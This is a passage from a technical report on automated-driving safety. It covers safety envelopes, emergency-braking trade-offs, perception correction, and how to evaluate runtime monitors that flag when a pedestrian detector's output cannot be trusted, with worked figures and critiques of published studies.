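| Checker without lane markings | f₁ | 10% |
| Checker with lane markings | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 51% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and note that the checker's original guarantee did not cover this case. Whether the risk is marginal depends on how often the two errors coincide, which engineers would have to measure.

### Limiting speed before anyone appears

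A safety envelope is a set of states from which the car can always stay safe. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, state the condition for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that a car in the safe set S when it begins to brake must stay in S. A car already moving too fast to stop in the space ahead is outside S, and no braking system can keep it safe.

One well-known safety envelope, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses formulas to calculate the distance a car must keep from each road user. The formulas are easy to verify, but they depend on positions and speeds supplied by perception. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), a position error of about 1 metre, half the width of a lane, can place an object in the wrong lane. A speed error of about 3 m/s is enough to confuse a standing pedestrian with a moving one. If the detector misses a pedestrian,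 RSS cannot calculate the distance the car must keep from that person.

An envelope based on visibility avoids this problem. The car works out which areas it cannot see into, such as the gap between the vans, and assumes that someone could step out of them. It then keeps to a speed from which it can stop before reaching that point. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the formula for v gives these limits:

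| Distance at which a person could appear | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 56 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 28 km/h |

For this to work, the car has to detect the vans, which are large, stationary and easy for lidar to pick up. It does not have to detect the pedestrian before she steps out. Once she does, some component must report her within the 0.5 seconds, so the envelope gives the other measures more time but does not replace them.

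A street lined with parked cars has a possible hiding place every few metres, so an automated car that assumed a person behind each of them would have to drive very slowly. Engineers therefore have to decide when a person stepping out is foreseeable enough to plan for. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, so it should be stated in the safety concept rather than hidden in a setting of the planning software.

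### The first second after an alarm

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian as she steps out 25 metres ahead, and the lidar checker has to save her. With illustrative delays, the sequence looks like this:

| Event | Time since she became visible |
|---|---|
| The lidar, which turns ten times a second, sweeps across her | 0.10 s at the latest |
| The checker computes an occupied space in the lane | 0.15 s |
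| A second sweep confirms it | 0.25 s |
| The checker finds no matching detection and orders braking | 0.30 s |
| The brakes reach full force | 0.60 s |

By then the car has covered 8.3 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.8 metres, so the car stops 2.9 metres short of her. If the checker waited six more frames for the detector to find her, full braking would begin at 0.90 seconds and the car would hit her at about 15 km/h. Skipping the second sweep would save 0.1 seconds, but a single stray reflection could trigger an emergency stop.

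Handing control to a driver would take too long here, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that it can be hazardous whenever a fast reaction is needed. Rueß and Burton observe that traditional safety engineering ultimately falls back on a responsible human operator, so a driverless car needs a different fallback.

### When braking is the hazard

Emergency braking can save a pedestrian, but on a motorway it can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car is driving at 120 km/h with another car 25 metres behind, which is too close but not unusual. The checker mistakes a reflection for an obstacle, and the automated car brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 16 metres, and the following car is travelling 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster. It hits the automated car 1.3 seconds later, still at that relative speed.

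If the automated car had slowed at only 2 m/s², the driver behind could have braked at 4 m/s² and avoided a collision by about 20 metres. Rueß and Burton treat the emergency braking function itself as safety-related, because braking at the wrong moment might cause severe harm.

The right response therefore depends on how certain the alarm is, how much time remains and what is behind the car. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the example car's stopping distance from 20.7 to 9.1 metres and does little harm if the alarm is false, so the car can do it at the first sign of trouble, such as a drop in image contrast. Full braking needs stronger evidence, such as a confirmed obstacle in the lane. The rate of false alarms determines how often passengers and following drivers experience unnecessary slowing or full braking.

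Some alarms leave enough time for other measures. If a camera becomes dirty, the car can switch to a backup sensor. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest making the output less specific. If a network cannot decide between "car" and "truck", the software can report "vehicle", which is often enough for planning. A Level 3 car that detects thickening fog can ask its user to take over well before visibility becomes critical.

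If none of this is enough, a Level 4 car enters a minimal risk condition. From 50 km/h, a gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. From 120 km/h, it takes 11 seconds and 185 metres, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car has to change lanes using perception that the alarm has just flagged as possibly unreliable.

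A fallback therefore needs some perception of its own. The car can store a stopping path planned before the alarm, and the fallback can use a separate lidar or radar to check that the path is still clear. Some designs, such as the connected dependability cage, also include a remote operator, who can help a stopped car move on but cannot react to a pedestrian within a third of a second.

### Correcting perception instead of stopping

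When the network's output is doubtful, the car can keep driving instead of stopping. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) make the car act on the worst case consistent with that output.

The method begins with a perception contract, which maps each true state of the road to the set of outputs the network might give. The true state is unknown during driving, so the method uses the contract in reverse. The preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of all true states that could have produced the output y. The software selects the riskiest state in this set that is still recoverable, and the controller acts as though it were real. For example, if the network reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead and, from experience, the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 34 metres, the car behaves as if the vehicle were 22 metres away.

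Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The true state must always lie in the set, and any control action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. They learn the set from data with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They run it repeatedly on the same input and use the spread of answers as the set. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs from three hours of simulated driving.

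They tested the method on a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With two common networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, only the nine in clear weather did. With the correction added, 33 of the other 45 (73%) also ended safely, and those runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

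Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the learned set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof holds only if it always does, so the result is a useful improvement but not a guarantee. The correction rescued 6, 12 and 15 out of 15 cases for the three controllers, although all of them had been safe with perfect perception. Engineers would therefore have to test the correction again with every new controller.

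The correction works on measurements such as the distance to a vehicle the software has already detected, but it does not transfer easily to a missed pedestrian. When the detector reports an empty road, a pedestrian could still be directly ahead. A car that always acted on the riskiest state consistent with that output would never drive. Engineers could exclude pedestrians from places that lidar shows to be empty, but then the protection would come from the lidar rather than the correction.

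### When one network does everything

An end-to-end driving network replaces most of the chain of detector, planner and controller. It takes in sensor data and outputs a path or even steering and brake commands.

An end-to-end network has no threshold that discards a pedestrian with a score of 0.35, so it could learn to slow down a little on weak evidence. But it also has no separate detector output on which engineers can measure misses and set requirements. They can still require the car not to drive into people, but they can no longer divide that requirement neatly between perception and planning.

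Many end-to-end networks also output lists of objects or lane markings. These help with diagnosis, but the network's path need not depend on them. A pedestrian who appears correctly in the object list may have no influence on the path, so a checker that inspects only the list can miss an unsafe path. The checker has to compare the path with the occupied space.

The lidar checker can do this because it does not depend on how the network computes its path. The driving network in the *Synergistic Simplex* experiments was an end-to-end model, TransFuser++, and the checker stopped the car before every obstacle in its lane. The tests took place in daylight, without traffic and with stationary obstacles. To simulate a network that does not react to an obstacle at all, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. A real network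 might instead react badly, for example by swerving around a pedestrian into oncoming traffic, and a checker that can only brake would be less effective in that case.

An end-to-end network also limits how the car can respond to an alarm. Perception correction needs a separate estimate of the road that can be corrected before the controller uses it, and an end-to-end network may not have one. TransFuser++ also had no input for passing it the checker's information about the missed obstacle, so the car could only stop. With a different driving system, whose planner accepted such information, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Engineers who want an end-to-end car to do more than stop after an alarm have to build that input into the network before training it, or give the car a second planner.

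## What a monitor should detect and how to judge it

A fallback helps only if something starts it in time. The lidar checker can start it for an obstacle in the lane, but engineers would also like a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the camera network's output should not be trusted. They first have to decide which event the alarm should signal.

### Three targets

Researchers have built monitors to detect three different events. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates them as follows.

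- An ODD monitor checks whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for. It mostly applies written rules to measurements such as position or rainfall, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the data on which the network was trained.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which the network's output is wrong.

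*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope as the set of all inputs x for which the network's output f(x) equals the correct output Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set, and only for those. The scope depends on the particular network, so retraining can move an image into or out of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead calls an input out-of-model-scope if it fails to activate the internal features that the network needs for its task.

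Three scenes show how the targets differ for the example car. The table lists what a perfect monitor of each kind would do.

| Scene | ODD monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billboard shaped like a giant teapot; the detector finds every pedestrian | Silent | Alarm | Silent |
| A cloudy afternoon on an ordinary street; the detector misses a pedestrian in a grey coat | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
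| Snow, which the ODD excludes; the detector finds every pedestrian | Alarm | Alarm, if the training data had no snow | Silent |

The teapot is harmless, so an alarm only slows the car down. In the second scene, a pedestrian may die even though the car is inside its ODD and the training data contain thousands of similar images. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor would help in that case.

### The argument for judging monitors by wrong outputs

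Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge every monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, whatever it was built to look for, partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They made test photographs brighter in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution is not obvious. Deciding whether an output is wrong is much easier, at least for labelled data.

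They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which is easy because testers know which images they took from elsewhere. They combined 27 test sets with two networks and counted how many of each network's errors the detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the images were blurred, brightened or manipulated, the detector missed a larger share and also rejected many correct outputs.

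What the monitors had to detect also affected which one looked best. One of the six caught clearly more of the network's errors than the others, but it was not clearly better at recognising unfamiliar images.

These experiments used small photographs and images of house numbers, not street scenes, so the percentages do not apply to automated driving. The main point does not depend on them.

### The best case for watching the distribution

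The strongest reason for a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs is that the perception network's measured error rates may not apply to them. Suppose testers have measured the network's miss rate on German city streets in ordinary weather, and the car drives into a dust storm. The network may still work, but nobody has measured how often it fails in dust. That is a reason to drive cautiously even if the network's current output happens to be correct.

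An out-of-distribution monitor also has a practical advantage, because developers can build it from the training data alone, whereas a monitor trained to recognise errors needs many examples of errors. Those examples come from situations the developers have already recorded, so a monitor trained on them may miss errors with new causes.

A safety argument needs the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches, which is hard to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure the false-alarm rate on familiar data, but have no data set that represents everything unfamiliar. They can compare two monitors on the same unfamiliar images, but this doesn't show what share of all unfamiliar images either would catch.

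Simple ODD checks are easier to quantify. In an example from the same work, half of all uses outside the intended scope happen because the vehicle has left Germany, and a position check detects 99% of those. The check therefore detects at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

It makes sense to keep an out-of-distribution monitor so that the vehicle can drive more cautiously when needed, for example by slowing down in a dust storm. But if engineers want to count the monitor as a risk reduction in the risk budget, they have to show how many of the detector's dangerous misses it catches.

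### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose testers run a monitor on 1,000 labelled frames. The detector's output is wrong in 100 of them and correct in 900. The monitor raises an alarm for 80 of the wrong outputs and 45 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | Share of wrong outputs without an alarm | 20/100 = 20% |
| Detection rate, or recall | Share of wrong outputs with an alarm | 80/100 = 80% |
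| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs with an alarm | 45/900 = 5% |
| Detection at 95% acceptance | Detection rate when the threshold lets 95% of correct outputs through | 80% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that concern a wrong output | 80/125 = 64% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a random correct one | Needs the scores of all frames; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |

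Ferreira and colleagues list these measures in their survey and warn against using plain accuracy when one kind of output is much rarer than the other. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be 90% accurate on these frames.

A monitor's detection rate is misleading without its false-alarm rate. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), one monitor detected every traffic sign of an unknown class but also raised an alarm for 99% of the signs of known classes.

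AUROC combines the results for all thresholds, including many that no car could use. Suppose Monitor A scores half of the wrong outputs above every correct one and scores the other half at random, so its AUROC is 0.75. Monitor B scores every wrong output above 90% of the correct outputs but below the remaining 10%, so its AUROC is 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Monitor A detects at least half of the wrong outputs and Monitor B detects none.

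### One unsafe output in 10,000

The precision of 64% depends on the mix of frames, in which one output in ten was wrong. If π is the share of wrong outputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose that on the road only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor still detects 80% of unsafe outputs with 5% false alarms. In 10,000 outputs, it catches 0.8 unsafe outputs on average and raises 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms. Its precision is 0.16%, or about one correct alarm in 626.

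At 20 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm per second, and a car that braked for each of them could not drive. For half of the alarms to be justified, the rate would have to fall to 0.008%. The contract for the detector allowed hard braking for a phantom pedestrian once per 1,000 hours. If the monitor had to meet the same limit and every alarm led to hard braking, it could raise only one false alarm in 72 million frames.

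Engineers can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but false alarms can persist from frame to frame just as misses do. A teapot billboard that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next four. Waiting for four more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, and the example car has only 0.31 seconds to spare.

A high false-alarm rate is easier to accept if the response to an alarm is mild, such as giving more weight to the radar. Publications often report detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is useful for comparing monitors but far too high for emergency braking.

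### Comparisons under equal conditions

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues compared three monitors, which examined the network's input, an inner layer and the output. Its 79 test sets contained traffic signs and small photographs with new classes, noise, sensor faults, changed conditions and deliberate attacks. Overall, the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and none was significantly better than the others.

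The benchmark also measured what happens when an alarm cancels the classifier's output. Its main score runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). On familiar German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors cancelled so many correct outputs. The classifier had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had to choose some alarm thresholds themselves, so better-tuned monitors might score higher.

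Larger comparisons gave similarly weak results. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no common method beat the network's own softmax score across a range of realistic failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar result for medical images and concluded that a method's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs does not reliably predict its success at detecting errors. The softmax score is a weak baseline, and a missed pedestrian may not have a softmax score at all, as *TRIM* (2026) also notes.

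*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that is closer to the example car. It tested monitors on a detector that found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. Each monitor rejected the photographs it classified as unsafe, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Three out-of-distribution methods raised the share of people found in the remaining photographs only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The researchers' own monitor, trained on photographs in which the detector had missed someone and others in which it had not, raised it to 84.5%.

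This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, although the comparison favours the trained monitor because the other three had no failure examples to learn from. A variant with a simpler final step reached 83.7%, so the gain seems to come mostly from training on real misses with access to the detector's internal features.

The result is weaker for unfamiliar images. Across cartoons, sketches, tattoos, bad weather and two other categories, the detector alone found 29.1% of people on average, and the trained monitor raised this to 34.2%. In rain, snow and fog, the category most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts these results.

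The measure also leaves out how many photographs the monitor rejected. The test photographs contained four people on average, and the detector missed more than a third of all people, so many photographs must have included at least one miss. A monitor that recognises these has to reject a large share of the photographs, but a car cannot skip that many frames.

### Why a good score on images need not mean a safer car

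To judge the effect on a whole system, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare it with and without the monitor. They score the safety and the progress that follow each output, and average three differences:

- Safety gain is safety with the monitor minus safety without it.
- Residual hazard is safety with perfect perception minus safety with the monitor.
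- Availability cost is progress without the monitor minus progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

One of their experiments closely resembles this report's example. A simulated car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian appears from between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector finds someone in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if image contrast drops too far or if detections change implausibly between frames. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and calculated the three measures in two ways.

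| Basis of the calculation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor detected about three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected few frames. But over whole runs, it prevented only about four out of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Much of that reduction comes from the set-up, in which the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, but it would still have braked unnecessarily.

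The errors a monitor catches may be the harmless ones, such as missed people on a distant pavement. Engineers should therefore report the monitor's detection rate separately for people at risk, as they should the detector's recall.

An alarm can also increase the risk. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects dangerous emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted unsafe candidate sites, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse one, just as braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision.

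Whole-system tests can expose such effects. Ferreira and colleagues' survey cites a comparison in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data missed. *EvoEye* (2026) tests monitors with the complete Apollo driving software, so real perception errors reach the planner.

### Time, computing and independence

A correct alarm can come too late to prevent a collision. In Guerin and colleagues' simulation, the car stops from one frame to the next, so the results do not show whether the alarms came early enough, whereas the example car takes two seconds to stop from 50 km/h at 7 m/s². If a monitor detects 80% of the detector's misses but half of these alarms come too late, it prevents at most 40% of the collisions, although late alarms can still reduce the impact speed.

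The monitor must also share the car's computer with the detector. In the 2021 benchmark, the monitors took about 96% of the total processing time. The fastest needed 25 milliseconds per image and the slowest 222, while the monitored classifiers needed at most 7. The example car receives a new frame every 50 milliseconds, so the slowest monitor would fall more than three frames further behind with each frame it processed. A faster processor would shorten these times, but a car's images are also much larger, which would lengthen them. Zimmermann and colleagues use a monitor that runs a second large network on every image, and they leave the resulting delay for future work.

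A monitor and its detector can fail for the same reasons, just as redundant channels can. A monitor that reads the detector's inner layers is particularly vulnerable to this, because heavy image noise can distort those layers. Engineers therefore have to measure the monitor's missed-error rate on the detector's real misses.

### Three monitors on a runway approach

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor in one system, using the three measures of Guerin and colleagues. Their framework, SwMF, classifies monitors by what they examine. Out-of-distribution monitors may use only the input, while any monitor that reads the network's inner layers or output counts as an out-of-model-scope monitor.

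Their example is an aircraft that must find the runway in a camera image while landing. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a permitted approach cone. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four image properties, such as brightness and saturation, against the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values near the end of the network with the values from correct detections on the training images. Even the ODD was hard to apply consistently, since only 64% of the images in the public training set lay inside the cone. The researchers removed the rest.

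The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The table gives the share of all images in each category. The last column, calculated here for comparison, shows the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Random monitor's safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
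| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider them complementary because their individual gains nearly add up. This is weak evidence, since the gains of three random monitors would also nearly add up. On these images, the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were little better than chance at finding errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor did about twice as well as chance.

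The results changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong in 81.6% of images. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of these errors, whereas the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image. This is the best experimental support for out-of-distribution monitoring, because that monitor's simple image check still worked when the network's internal values had become unreliable. The monitor was also overcautious. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the detector was right in 71%.

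Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system. Unlike a landing aircraft, a car on a street has no approach cone and has to find far more than one object, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to test monitors than as a source of error rates for driving.

### Criteria for relying on a monitor

A safety concept may rely on a monitor only to the extent that its developers can show the following. The figures apply to the example car.

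1. **Target:** The developers state which event triggers the alarm, and what the car does in response.
2. **Dangerous errors:** They define a wrong output by its consequences, for instance a pedestrian in or near the lane whom the detector misses for more than six frames.
3. **Real misses:** They measure the detection rate on independent encounters in which this detector missed someone, and report it separately for conditions such as night and rain. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 misses, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 71% to 87%.
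4. **Fixed threshold:** They set the alarm threshold before the final test and do not adjust it to the test data.
5. **False alarms per hour:** They measure these on ordinary drives, where errors are as rare as they will be in use, and set a limit that suits the response.
6. **Warning time:** They count an alarm as a success only if the car can still avoid the collision.
7. **Simple rivals:** The monitor beats random rejection at the same alarm rate, and the detector's own confidence score wherever one exists.
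8. **Effect on the car:** In tests of the whole car, collisions become rarer with the monitor switched on, including any that its false alarms cause.
9. **Computing load:** The monitor keeps up with 20 frames per second on the car's own computer while the detector is running, and the car notices if the monitor stops working.
10. **Shared causes:** The developers test the monitor under the noise, glare and sensor faults that disturb the detector.
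11. **New versions:** They repeat the tests whenever they retrain the detector.

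## Monitoring the input and the driving conditions

The easiest monitors to build check the car's location, the weather and whether the camera image is usable before the perception network runs. A check on rain or blur still works after developers retrain the network. But these monitors don't use the network's internal state or output, so they can warn only that a missed detection has become more likely.

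### Limits on place, weather and light

For the example car, an ODD monitor could check that the car is inside the mapped part of the city and that there is no snow. Satellite positions can be several metres off between tall buildings, so developers set the monitor's limit some distance inside the mapped area's true boundary.

Many cars already have a rain sensor, which shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle at which dry glass reflects nearly all of it. Water drops on the outside let some of the light escape. The sensor therefore measures water on the glass, but the safety concept depends on road grip and visibility. A road stays wet after the rain stops, so the monitor should keep the restriction in place for a while.

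On a wet road, the example car can stop within 25 metres from 40 km/h but not from 50 km/h, so a sensible response to rain is to drive at 40 km/h near parked vans rather than stop. Engineers use two thresholds to keep the car from switching back and forth between speeds when a reading hovers around the limit. For example, the car might slow down when the light falls below 50 lux and speed up again only above 100 lux.

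These sensors measure conditions at the car, but the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, perhaps in a fog bank or in the glare at the end of a tunnel. A monitor has to examine the image to determine what the camera can see there.

### Measuring blur, glare, blockage and fog

Blur softens edges. A common way to measure it is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel's brightness I with that of its four neighbours:

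L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

Suppose a dark coat with brightness 40 borders a white van with brightness 200. At a sharp vertical edge, L is 160 on one side and −160 on the other. If blur spreads the edge over several pixels (40, 80, 120, 160, 200), L is only 40 and −40 at its ends and zero in between. The squares of these values are 16 times smaller, so the variance of L over the image drops sharply. But a plain white wall gives a low variance even in perfect focus, and sensor noise can raise the variance of a blurred image.

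A monitor can detect glare by counting the pixels at maximum brightness. It can detect dirt on the lens by finding areas of the image that stay the same while the car moves. The dirt check takes several seconds of driving, which is fast enough for dried mud but too slow for a sudden splash.

Fog reduces contrast with distance. If V is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, the share that remains at distance d is

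C(d)/C(0) = exp(−3d/V)

With V = 200 metres, the pedestrian 25 metres ahead keeps 69% of her contrast. With V = 50 metres, she keeps 22%.

An average over the whole frame can hide a local problem. An adult 25 metres from a camera with a 60° field of view appears about 113 pixels tall and 33 wide, or 0.2% of the frame. Glare that covers only that person barely changes the average. Engineers can divide the frame into 144 tiles of 120 by 120 pixels and check each one, but any of the 144 checks can then raise a false alarm.

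### Autoencoders

Developers can write checks for specific problems such as blur or glare, but only for those they anticipate. An autoencoder is a neural network that can flag unusual images without anyone specifying the problems in advance. Its first half compresses the image x into a much shorter list of numbers, and its second half reconstructs an image x̂ from that list. Developers train it on ordinary driving images to make x̂ as similar to x as possible. Because the short list cannot hold every detail, the network learns to use regularities such as the usual look of roads and cars, and it tends to do poorly at reconstructing images that lack them.

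The monitor computes the reconstruction error over all n pixel values and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ:

r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² > τ

To set τ, developers compute r for ordinary images held out from training, because the autoencoder reconstructs its training images unusually well. They then choose a false-alarm rate. With 10,000 images and a rate of 0.1%, τ is the error that only ten of the images exceed. At 20 frames per second, this still produces about 72 false alarms an hour. The procedure sets only the false-alarm rate, so developers need labelled misses to find out how many of the detector's misses lie above τ.

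Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image can hide small unusual objects here too. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean error r is 0.002 for a typical street, and the person in the dinosaur costume has an error of 0.1. If the person fills 0.2% of the frame, r rises by about 10%, which can easily be less than the difference between two ordinary streets. A tree with thousands of leaves may raise it more. Dense fog can even lower r, because a nearly uniform grey image is easy to reconstruct. Developers can compute the error tile by tile to detect small objects, and add a lower threshold on r to catch images such as those of dense fog.

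### Learning readable rules

Hand-written limits usually treat each condition separately, although a detector may cope with darkness and with low contrast but not with both. The 2025 monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns such combinations from the detector's own errors and expresses them as fuzzy rules, in which a scene can match a condition to some degree instead of fully or not at all. It learns in these steps:

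1. The developers run the detector on a labelled image and record φ = 1 if it missed an object and φ = 0 if it did not.
2. They describe the image by its conditions o. In the case study these were weather, type of street and time of day, taken from human labels, and five values computed from the image: brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether it was blurry or low in contrast.
3. The monitor predicts φ from o. The program updates a running accuracy score, and only then uses the image for training.
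4. If o resembles an existing group of conditions, called a datacloud, the program adds it and updates the group's average, the prototype. Otherwise it starts a new datacloud.
5. The program merges or deletes dataclouds according to how much they contribute to the predictions.
6. Once the accuracy is high enough for the application, the program saves the rules and notifies a person to review them.

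The degree to which o belongs to datacloud k, with prototype pₖ and spread σₖ, is

μₖ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − pₖ‖² / σₖ²)

This is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σₖ and 0.1 at three times that distance. Each datacloud gives one rule: if o resembles pₖ, then φₖ is a weighted sum of the conditions. An engineer can look at the prototype as an ordinary photograph, but the learned weights are harder to interpret.

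The researchers tested the method on YOLOv5x6, a public object detector, with images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They used 6,127 images for learning and 2,626 for validation. The program found ten dataclouds and linked eight of them to reliable detection, including snowy city streets by day. The other two covered very dark city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days with certain values of brightness, contrast and clearness.

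The researchers used these results to write an ODD description in the format of the ISO 34503 standard. It permits four kinds of weather and excludes the two unreliable combinations. Each exclusion lists the values at the prototype, for example a brightness of 18.2 on clear nights, but an engineer would also need to know where the excluded region ends. The researchers acknowledge that a single prototype may not represent a condition well.

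Even within the eight dataclouds classed as reliable, they put the rate of dangerous misses at up to 23% for a car that drives at 40 km/h and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. Such a car meets 80 stopped vehicles an hour, which gives up to about 18 dangerous misses an hour. They count each miss as a crash, which is pessimistic because a tracker would bridge many of them, but even a much lower rate would be far too high for a driverless car.

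### How well the rules worked as a monitor

In a second experiment, the researchers used the rules to raise alarms on the validation images inside the new ODD and compared the rules with three standard classifiers trained on the same conditions. The table converts the published fractions into approximate rates, assuming every monitor received the same set of about 2,290 images. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have equal detection and false-alarm rates.

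| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 45% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 3% |

None of the four was clearly better than chance. The fuzzy rules produced few false alarms mainly because they produced few alarms at all. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieved. The fuzzy rules caught none of the roughly 13 dangerous misses. The neural network caught 11, but only by raising an alarm on more than three quarters of the images.

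The researchers attribute the small safety gain to the detector already working in conditions where it is reliable, with little room to improve. This doesn't convincingly explain the result for misses in general, because the detector missed at least one object in nearly half of these images. A more likely reason is that weather and brightness describe the whole image, whereas a miss often depends on one small part of it. Two photographs of the same street on the same overcast afternoon get nearly the same prediction, even if the detector finds everyone in one and misses a pedestrian in the other.

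### What the rules explain

A rule such as "unreliable on very dark city streets" describes when the detector fails, but not why. There may be too little light for an ordinary camera to show the pedestrian, or the training data may have contained too few dark streets. Better headlights or an infrared camera would help in the first case, and more night-time training images in the second. Engineers could find out which cause applies by retraining the detector with more of these images and measuring whether it misses fewer pedestrians.

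The conditions in a rule may not cause the misses. Suppose a detector misses 2% of all objects, whatever the weather. It then misses at least one object in 10% of images with five objects and in 33% of images with 20. If the overcast city scenes in the data contained more objects, the program would learn to associate clouds with misses, although the clouds had no effect.

Even so, a rule of this kind can help developers decide which images to collect next and which conditions to leave out of the ODD. The rule treats the detector as a black box, so developers don't need access to the detector's inner layers to update the rule after retraining. But the evidence does not support relying on the rule to start the fallback.

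### Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) centres on its monitor for poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary. A visibility alarm is therefore meant to alert the driver, not to trigger an automatic stop as it would in the driverless example car.

In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras' view was no longer good enough. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com, a Tesla with FSD engaged had killed a pedestrian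 in one of the crashes.

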